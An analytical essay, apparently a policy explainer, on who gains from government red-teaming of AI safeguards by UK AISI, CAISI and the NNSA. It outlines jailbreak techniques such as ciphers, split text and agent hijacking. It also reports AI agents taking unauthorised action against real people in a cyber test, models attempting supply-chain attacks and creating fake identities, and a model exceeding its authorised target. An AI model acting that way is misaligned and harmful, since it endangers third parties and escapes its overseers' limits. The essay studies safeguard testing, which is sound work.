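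It's also unclear how much the published findings depended on national-security knowledge. An outside researcher could learn about false annotations, ciphers, text split into pieces and agent hijacking from public work on AI and computer security. Testers may have used secret knowledge in ways neither side would publish, for example to identify which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and so which answers from a model would be most dangerous. The claim that the state supplies something no contractor can sell is therefore plausible, but the companies' posts don't prove it.

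The value of avoiding harm depends on how much the testing reduces the chance of an incident. Suppose a serious case of misuse would cost OpenAI 1% of its 2025 revenue, or about $131 million, in lost business and legal expenses. Testing that lowered the chance of such a case by half a percentage point would be worth about $650,000 to the company, the same as the higher bounty estimate. A reduction of five percentage points would be worth $6.5 million.

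But most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to OpenAI. If the attack also did $10 billion of damage to them, a half-percentage-point reduction in its probability would be worth $50 million to the public. The company would then receive little more than 1% of the total benefit. Both damage figures are invented, but by any realistic estimate, a catastrophe would do much more damage to the public than to the company. The argument that testing prevents disasters is therefore better evidence that the public benefits than that developers do.

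Liability could change this. If a court made OpenAI pay for the full $10 billion in damage, the same testing would save the company another $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie want the law to assign responsibility for harm clearly, so that developers have a reason to invest in rigorous evaluation. A company that expects to escape most of the cost has less reason to pay for tests that mainly protect other people, and governments may decide to pay instead.

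Someone who thinks the arrangement is unfair could still call it a subsidy, because the company creates the risk and earns the revenue while taxpayers pay to make the product safer. This objection is about who should pay, so it doesn't matter that the bill is small. In the same way, a factory should pay to clean up its own waste even if the town could easily afford to.

### What the companies contribute

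The companies' best reply is that they already spend a lot on this testing. Suppose OpenAI's support for UK AISI's testing took two engineers four months full-time, at the same $2 million a year each. That support would have cost OpenAI about $1.3 million, twice what the reports were worth at the higher bounty price. If so, OpenAI either valued the findings well above the bounty price or took part for other reasons, such as the credibility that government testing may bring.

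The company also has to pay to protect its models without safeguards and its design documents while outsiders use them. Neither company has published what it spent on this, and a budget would not include the largest possible cost, that of a leak, unless one happened.

OpenAI's 5,000-plus hours of other biological safeguard testing also count against the idea that it left the work to the state. If UK AISI's testing took five people four months, or about 3,000 hours after holidays, OpenAI's other testing was more than one and a half times as large. But hours are a poor measure of skill, and if the institute's testers found flaws that the other testing missed, their work was worth more than their share of the hours.

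Developers can also point out that some of the flaws were hard to reach without privileged access. This lowers the estimate of harm avoided, but it doesn't show that the developers would have found those flaws themselves. OpenAI's own staff could see everything UK AISI saw, and the institute still sent them more than a dozen reports.

There is no public sign that either institute charges developers for testing, and the companies' posts don't mention a payment in either direction. It's less clear who pays for the computing. The UK institute promises recruits "ample compute" without saying where it comes from. Anthropic gives participants in its bounty program free access, so it might do the same for government testers, but it hasn't said so.

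These costs could be large, because automated attacks use a lot of computing. The Star described UK AISI's testers sending thousands of automated questions and prompts to a single chatbot. The institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It was referring to tests of how well models can hack, but the same problem applies to long searches for jailbreaks.

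The companies do give British public bodies free use of their models on other projects. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in model credits for a government biosecurity initiative. The credits are not for UK AISI, whose annual budget is a third of that amount. Providing them probably costs the companies less than £200 million, since the price of using a model normally covers more than the computing needed to run it.

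A levy on developers would address the complaint that taxpayers are paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. At the top of that range, two companies could cover UK AISI's annual budget, including its work unrelated to safeguards.

They want the shared fund, rather than the companies, to choose and pay the assessors. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, the auditor that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from the company. Public funding avoids this conflict of interest. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

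A fee would be hard to introduce while testing remains voluntary, because a company unwilling to pay could refuse access. Anthropic reportedly withheld a new model from UK AISI in autumn 2026 even though there was no fee, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

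## The view that the state gains expertise and early warning it could not buy

The AI Security Institute says its safeguard testing is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. The developer gets a repaired product, but the repair loses its value once a new product replaces the old one. The testers can use what they learn about attacking and defending models on later products and on other companies' products. On this view, the government gains most because it keeps knowledge it could not have bought from a contractor.

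Most of the people who have argued this publicly are ministers responsible for the institute. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025) that partnerships with AI companies let the government run scientific tests of new capabilities and their risks. Narayan said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that Britain was building the ability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

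The sums involved help their case, because a government that spends heavily can gain a lot from slightly better advice. Hiring UK AISI's testers for four months would have cost OpenAI about £2.5 million, on the highest of the earlier estimates. The 2026 Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If the institute's advice made that spending 1% more effective, the gain would be £5 million. The 1% is invented, and the advice would draw on all the institute's work rather than on one engagement with OpenAI.

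### What testers learn by attacking

A developer's safety report often gives the share of harmful prompts that a model refused. A government also needs to know how long a determined attacker would take to get past the refusals, and somebody has to attack the model to find that out. For example, GPT-5 had a perfect record of refusals in SecureBio's written tasks, even though UK AISI was finding jailbreaks.

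Testers who see a system before launch, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, also learn how its designers think. After seeing several unfinished defences, they can recognise a weak design when another company proposes it, and can tell a minister whether a promised safeguard is likely to work.

A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, for instance if the model makes mistakes while working in a cipher. Testers with access to unprotected models can check for this. UK AISI found that its universal jailbreaks extracted prohibited information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have given it. The safeguards therefore delayed a successful attacker but barely reduced what the attacker got, which matters to officials planning for such an attack.

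The institute can also compare different companies' unreleased safeguards, which no developer can do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while other systems took specialists many hours to break. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort each company made and which products it chose to protect.

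The institute also found that more capable models are only slightly better at resisting attacks. Scores on a standard science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. So a government can't count on safeguards improving just because models become more capable. However, the attack data came from a public competition, so the institute didn't need privileged access to learn this.

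Hands-on testing gives officials direct knowledge of dangerous failures, but it can put other people at risk in a way that reading reports doesn't. According to UK AISI's list of its publications, AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests in 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on.

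### How long safeguards take to break

The institute first published test results in May 2024. All five models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers without any serious attempt to get around their safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

By December 2025, the institute could measure how much longer it took to break one model's safeguards than another's. The Trends Report's 40-fold increase in that time comes from a test in which experts posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading models. They needed ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. Both models then complied with harmful requests at a similarly high rate, so the two times can be fairly compared.

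The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the testers had to invent a new jailbreak for the later model, which explains part of the difference. The first company had left a known weakness unfixed, which is a serious failing but easier to fix than a weakness nobody has found.

The institute didn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. Since companies differ so much, some of the 40-fold gap may reflect differences between developers rather than change over time. Seven hours is also only one working day for an expert, which a criminal group with the right skills could spare, although the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

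The institute doesn't seem to have published a second edition, since none appears in UK AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026. The best later figure comes from May 2026, when the New York Times reported that the red team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the time for the better-protected model in the Trends Report, but the earlier test concerned biology. The similar times may mean that companies had begun to protect models against hacking almost as well as against biological misuse, though one result can't establish that.

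Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the searching, a long attack may take little expert time, so a later edition would also have to count the cost of computing.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

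In November 2026, the institute's directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the risk that AI companies would soon use AI to build better AI with no human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they were highly uncertain.

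Part of their evidence was the institute's measurements of models' hacking ability. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest cyber tasks that a model can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat the revised trend. Over a year, the earlier rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the revised rate by 5.9.

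Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November, and the institute published it that day at his request. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. He called for international agreement on human control of AI, openness from developers, independent checks, and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

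This is a clear case of technical advice reaching a prime minister within days, but it is harder to tell how much difference the advice made. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and 10 Downing Street said his view came from those conversations as well as from the institute. He might have heard much the same warning without any government testers, but the institute added a judgement from people who don't sell AI models.

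Some of the measures were a response to a cyberattack, not to the letter. The attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

Safeguard testing probably contributed even less, because de Zoete and Burnikell were mainly worried about people losing control of advanced AI, a much wider problem than stopping a user from getting forbidden advice. The letter did say that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", which fits the institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

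### Zero Energy

On 1 December, two days after the date on the letter, the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack practice. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The institute spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

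Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. It had to take control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The institute's earlier ranges contained a planted route for an attacker to find, but this one didn't. The results below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

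| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. But the institute thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have produced better results.

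OpenAI's protections against hacking were off throughout, so Zero Energy is a capability evaluation. It shows the value of government access to models rather than of safeguard testing in particular.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published advice alongside the results. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems they couldn't maintain.

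The public warning came two weeks after OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a Guardian report. GPT-6 Astra had been out since early September, and a government spokesperson told LBC (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*) that the institute had tested it before release. Officials may have known how capable it was months before businesses did.

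The public versions have protections against use for hacking, but anyone can cheaply strip the trained refusals out of an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. Still, the warning came early for open-weight models, which Haigh said were four to six months behind the best ones. If that holds, one as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could appear between early January and early March 2027, which would give defenders one to three months from the warning. UK AISI has cautioned that its earlier measurements of this gap don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

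Safeguard testing plays a part in this kind of warning because a government can learn from it how hard a model's safeguards are to break, which it can't learn from a capability test. Until open-weight models catch up, a criminal who wants Astra's abilities has to get past OpenAI's safeguards. Safeguards that would hold for months give defenders time to prepare, but if an expert can break them in an afternoon, skilled attackers already have what they need.

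### What a contractor could have supplied

Some of this expertise was for sale. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped the institute build Zero Energy. Another private firm, Irregular, tested GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard hacking challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government with no testers of its own could have learned from Irregular that hacking ability had improved substantially.

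A contractor could supply the test score, but the judgement that followed would have been much harder to buy. Haigh could estimate what the result meant for British networks because the NCSC knows how well organisations there usually protect themselves, and a contractor could not supply that knowledge. The NCSC had also reviewed Zero Energy's security design, so it knew how the simulated company compared with real ones.

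A government also needs its own experts to judge what it buys. Without them, it would have to take a contractor's or developer's results on trust. This is probably the strongest reason for officials to do at least some of the red-teaming themselves, even when a private firm could do it just as well.

Access has also given Britain some diplomatic standing. The New York Times reported that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Seven months later, Burnham was offering those countries the institute's expertise. That offer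 would be less valuable if the institute lost its access, as it briefly did in autumn 2026.

The American case is weaker, at least on the public evidence. CAISI has a much smaller budget, has repeatedly changed directors and has stopped publishing its research. It may be giving officials excellent warnings in private but, unlike in Britain, nobody outside the government can trace a warning from a test to a decision.

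### Whether the expertise stays

Much of what the state gains is knowledge held by people whom AI companies would like to hire. Someone who spends two years breaking the defences of every major developer becomes more valuable to all of them. The $2 million a year that a company was earlier assumed to pay for testers is about ten times the institute's top salary.

The institute has still recruited well. It had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff two years later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Xander Davies, the Harvard-trained computer scientist who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

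There are no published figures on how many testers leave or where they go. This is a serious gap, because the value of their expertise to the state depends on how long they stay. The institute has to replace about a third of its testers every year if they stay three years on average, but only a sixth if they stay six.

The institute's leadership has changed quickly. Beaumont was director in December 2025, but de Zoete and Burnikell were running the institute by November 2026. Parliament has also worried about people moving from government into industry. In a letter Parliament published in September 2026, a committee raised concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role. But Clifford's move is weak evidence of whether testers stay.

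When a tester leaves, the institute keeps its software, its cyber ranges and its records of past attacks. Details of one company's classifier go out of date quickly, so they would soon lose much of their value even if the tester stayed. A tester's sense of where to look for the next weakness is harder to replace.

The state can also benefit when people move between government and industry. Some of the institute's senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and brought knowledge that those companies had paid for. A tester who leaves for a developer may build better safeguards there, which would benefit the public. But if a tester sees Anthropic's unreleased defences and then joins OpenAI, Anthropic may be less willing to share as much next time.

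### Whether the knowledge reaches other officials

Safeguard designs are trade secrets, and sharing a working jailbreak is dangerous, so the institute has good reasons to tell few people what it knows, even within government. But a police force or health department gains little from knowledge that only the testers have.

The government has set up several ways around this problem. The institute has a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and it assesses AI's risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In December 2025, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Colleagues can benefit without the secret details, since someone planning a response to an attack may only need to know that a certain kind of safeguard fails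 within a day.

Zero Energy shows that the institute's results can reach the NCSC and become public advice. But the institute owned that test, so it could share the findings without revealing how OpenAI's safeguards work. There is no public example of another department changing its plans because of a weakness found in a company's safeguards. Such decisions would probably be secret, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence that none has been made.

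Parliament has had more trouble getting access to the institute. In July 2026, a committee studying AI and the workforce asked to meet the institute's staff and waited almost two months for a reply. The date it was offered fell during a recess, when members would be unavailable, according to the committee's letter, published by UK Parliament. MPs vote on AI law and the institute's funding, so they also need some of its knowledge.

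### What the government does with a warning

Early warning is valuable only to the extent that it helps people avoid harm. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year after the election. The institute's experts were available to advise the government during that time. The measures Downing Street listed after the November 2026 letter didn't include a bill either.

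A government can use a warning without passing a law, for example by changing its advice or its spending. In April 2026, after testing Mythos, the institute urged organisations to attend to "cybersecurity basics", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. That month, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before.

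According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh conceded in December that his own advice wasn't new either, but said organisations now needed to follow it more urgently. Repeating old advice can still help, since a security manager may find it easier to get money for repairs after a frightening test result.

The attack on the DWP suggests that much can be left undone after a warning. Investigators hadn't established its cause when Burnham spoke, so nobody knows whether following the April advice would have prevented it. But he ordered the rapid review of every department's defences only after the attack, more than seven months after his predecessor's ministers had told businesses to attend to their own.

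## The view that the public gains most because fixes and methods spread

A repair to ChatGPT protects its users even if they have never heard of UK AISI, whereas a government warning helps only the people who act on it. On this view, asking whether the company or the government gains more from the testing leaves out everyone else who benefits.

OpenAI claims that the work is "raising the bar for the wider industry". It argues that hands-on testing helps governments develop best practices, which then improve security at other companies. NIST says CAISI and UK AISI are working towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models.

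Knowledge of an attack can help many companies because it is easy to copy. In the hypothetical £1 million test, if the company would have found nine of the ten flaws itself, the public merely broke even. But if three similar rivals also had the tenth flaw and fixed it when they heard about it, that would prevent another £3 million of harm to other people for almost no extra public money. A company has little reason to pay for tests that protect its competitors' customers, so the spread of fixes is also the best argument for funding the tests with taxes.

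The benefit could spread through safer products, published methods and tools, or rivals fixing a weakness that testers found at one company. The strength of the evidence varies widely across these three routes.

### Safer products

Safer products are the best-documented public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic describe specific fixes, and UK AISI agrees that OpenAI's safeguards became much stronger. Users benefited most clearly when OpenAI fixed the vulnerability that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, because the fix protected them regardless of what other companies did.

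Biological safeguards give less certain protection, because malicious users who are blocked can switch to another company's model. Public safety therefore depends largely on the weakest safeguards among the models capable enough to help them.

Those safeguards can be very weak. Rich Barton-Cooper, co-author of the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. If xAI left the weakness open, someone blocked by Claude's classifiers could have used xAI's model instead. xAI joined CAISI's testing seven months later, so government testers may since have found the same problem.

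A fix at OpenAI makes OpenAI's product safer, but it protects the public from a determined attacker only if comparable models are about as hard to misuse.

### Published methods and tools

Inspect, UK AISI's free, open-source program for testing AI models, has spread. Teams that use it don't have to write their own code to give a model tasks and score the answers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry standard and make it much cheaper to start a testing company.

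They also expect British firms to benefit more than others, because those firms could hire people trained on Inspect and work with the team that develops it. British taxpayers would then get something back for work that otherwise mostly improves American products.

But people use Inspect for all kinds of evaluation, so its popularity is weak evidence that lessons from attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards have spread. The institute could have written Inspect without access to any unreleased classifier.

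UK AISI's guidance on evaluating safeguards and CAISI's work on agent hijacking are more closely related to the red-teaming. OpenAI's description of the attack on ChatGPT Agent is also useful, because any company that sells an agent can now check whether its engineers have dismissed a software flaw that becomes dangerous when combined with hijacking. OpenAI expects this overlap between conventional security and agent security to require "a range of new best practices", and much of that guidance was therefore still to come. No developer seems to have said publicly that it changed its defences because of the institutes' guidance, although a security team could easily make such changes without announcing them.

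Companies have begun to agree on a standard scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to AI Frontiers. It could eventually make reports from different companies comparable, which the September 2025 posts were not. But the companies wrote it after the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, days after the model's launch. The government contributed by applying pressure, and there is no sign that the scale came out of its cooperative testing.

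Some standards can't spread because outsiders can't read them. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models by the beginning of August 2026 but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies outside the process therefore can't adopt the framework's standards.

### From one company to its rivals

Rival AI companies probably share many weaknesses. Any company that screens a powerful model with a weaker one could have the same trouble with disguised requests that Anthropic had.

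Testers can carry this knowledge between companies themselves. Someone who learned a technique while testing Anthropic's safeguards can try it on a Google model and tell Google only about the flaw in its own product, so Google can act on the report without learning Anthropic's secrets. This became easier for CAISI once Google, Microsoft and xAI joined its testing program.

CAISI may not have the people to do this often. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the center lacked the staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing, but she thought the new partnerships could help by providing more resources (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

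Neither institute has described reusing an attack in this way. Experienced testers probably do, but the full terms of their access aren't public and may restrict reuse. OpenAI says its agent safeguards use lessons from its earlier work on biological misuse, some of it with UK AISI, but that knowledge moved between two teams at the same company.

Companies can also share what they learn with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The Forum had already told other members about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, but they could have read about those anyway.

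Eleven months later, the Forum reported that sharing vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks had helped members improve their security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no figures, describes no case in which one member fixed a flaw after hearing about it from another, and does not mention whether any of the shared jailbreaks came from government testers. The claim that rival companies fix weaknesses found by the institutes is therefore plausible but unproven.

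Part of the reason is the same secrecy that limits what the institutes can tell other officials. The Forum has warned that sharing loses value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or harm to their competitive position (Frontier Model Forum, May 2026).

According to AI Frontiers, the confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties don't make clear whether an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Anthropic's newer program for hacking jailbreaks explicitly allows this. If the government testers' agreements are similarly unclear, the first company to receive a report may have to decide whether its competitors hear about it.

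Conventional software has had a way to deal with this problem since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute, takes reports of flaws, helps every affected company fix them, and then publishes an advisory. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI models into the same process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies don't have to cooperate.

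### The nuclear classifier

The clearest promise to pass a safeguard on to rivals came from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

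After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern building a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build a classifier. They generated test conversations, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Because the conversations were invented, neither the NNSA's classified information nor Anthropic's user chats had to be shared.

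Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so roughly 80 were harmless.

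Getting 80 right in a row is good, but it is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4%. That would be a serious problem in real use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. The classifier did raise false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified those conversations as harmless. At the time, Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on only part of Claude's traffic.

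Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, called the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". In *Anthropic has a plan*, she argued that the classifier is pointless if Claude never learned nuclear secrets. But a model could still help by combining public facts. Nuclear experts consulted by the Forum raised this possibility, though they were discussing attacks on civilian facilities rather than weapon design.

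The classifier is better evidence than the September 2025 posts are that governments can supply knowledge a company couldn't buy. The experts at the Forum's workshops said it was hard to assess nuclear risks from AI without access to highly classified information. The NNSA has that access and could decide what was safe to pass on.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced doing so. Implementation may be harder than the spokesperson suggested, because Anthropic described the approach as a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". A rival might therefore need its own agreement with the agency, and the staff to build and maintain a classifier.

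The Frontier Model Forum's later publications don't establish whether other members use Anthropic's classifier. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard and doesn't mention Anthropic's. But it deals with civilian sites, so there was little reason to discuss a tool for detecting weapons work. The Forum also publishes information on nuclear topics only after careful review, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. Another member may be using a version of the classifier without saying so.

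The partnership was in doubt by March 2026. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The classifier would still work if the partnership ended, but Anthropic would lose the NNSA's help in keeping it up to date.

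### Companies that don't take part, and models anyone can download

A developer with no agreement can use Inspect and read about the attacks on ChatGPT Agent without giving up engineers' time or revealing trade secrets. This may annoy the companies that do contribute, but the public gains whenever another product becomes safer. Contributing companies still get the most useful information, a detailed account of what is wrong with their own products. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, which would narrow this gap.

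Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a much bigger limitation. Anthropic can screen conversations with Claude because they pass through its computers, but no company can do that for a model running on a criminal's own machine. Even a perfect safeguard on Claude therefore protects the public only until an open-weight model can give the same dangerous help.

If Haigh's estimate of four to six months for hacking is right, defenders have some time to repair their networks. A few months would help less against a biological attack, because vaccines and better hospital defences usually take longer to prepare.

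Some of what the testers learn is useful for downloadable models too. Evaluators can run Inspect on these models to find out how dangerous they are. A business that builds an agent on one can use published advice to protect its customers from hijacking. It has good reason to keep that protection in place, even though a criminal who downloads the same model will remove anything that stops it giving forbidden help.

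## Whether government testing lends companies credibility, and who controls what is published

A company can benefit from government testing even if the testers find nothing, because it can tell customers, investors and legislators that government experts examined its product. They may take this to mean that the government approves of the product, even though the government has not endorsed it. On this view, the testing protects the company's reputation whether or not any safeguard improves.

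OpenAI openly acknowledges that it benefits commercially from its work with the institutes. Its September 2025 post lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results and adds that partnerships with rigorous evaluators "strengthen confidence in the security of our systems", but it gives no figures for either effect. This benefit is legitimate if the safeguards improved, since customers then have better reason to trust the product. The testing gives OpenAI undeserved credibility only if it raises customers' confidence by more than it raises their safety.

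### How companies cite the institutes

Anthropic's Transparency Hub page describes how the company is meeting voluntary commitments such as those AI companies made at the Seoul summit. The July 2026 version names UK AISI and CAISI as outside evaluators, as bodies Anthropic works with when sharing information on risks, and as partners in the science of evaluation. These entries are reasonable evidence that Anthropic lets outsiders test its models, but none mentions a finding, so readers can't learn from them how the models did.

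Further down the same page, Anthropic writes that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak against the latest version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It doesn't say there who looked or for how long. A reader who has just seen the institutes' names may assume that government testers tried and failed, which could be true, but nothing on the page establishes it.

Developers give more detail in system cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities. OpenAI left those tests out of its launch announcement and included a flattering comparison of its own, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond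 its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

Socket sells security products, so it has some interest in alarming its readers. But the contrast shows how a company can publish an unwelcome result and still keep it away from most customers, who are more likely to read an announcement than a system card. OpenAI did make the card more cautious six days later, adding a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

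Companies could also use the institutes to answer critics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic named neither institute in the reported reply, which is slight evidence against the idea that companies use government testers to deflect criticism. But naming UK AISI would have been awkward at the time, because Anthropic had reportedly kept its newest model from the institute.

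The British government supplied reassurance itself when a Cabinet Office spokesperson told City AM that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post relaying a report by Axios, the US commerce secretary said on 1 September that the administration trusted Anthropic, while the Pentagon still called the company a supply-chain risk. If the report is accurate, the two departments can't both have based their positions on safeguard test results, and perhaps neither did.

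OpenAI has also used CAISI in an argument about who should regulate AI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, and Congress to set a single national standard. He thinks states shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources, access to classified systems and the "capacity to work closely with our teams".

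He has a point, since CAISI struggles to hire testers and fifty states would find it harder still. But the arrangement would also suit OpenAI, which would deal with one tester it already knows instead of several new ones. The better CAISI's reputation, the easier it is to tell a state legislature to leave testing alone. So OpenAI can benefit from that reputation even when CAISI isn't testing an OpenAI product.

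Lehane supports independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections, and he praises laws in California, New York and Illinois.

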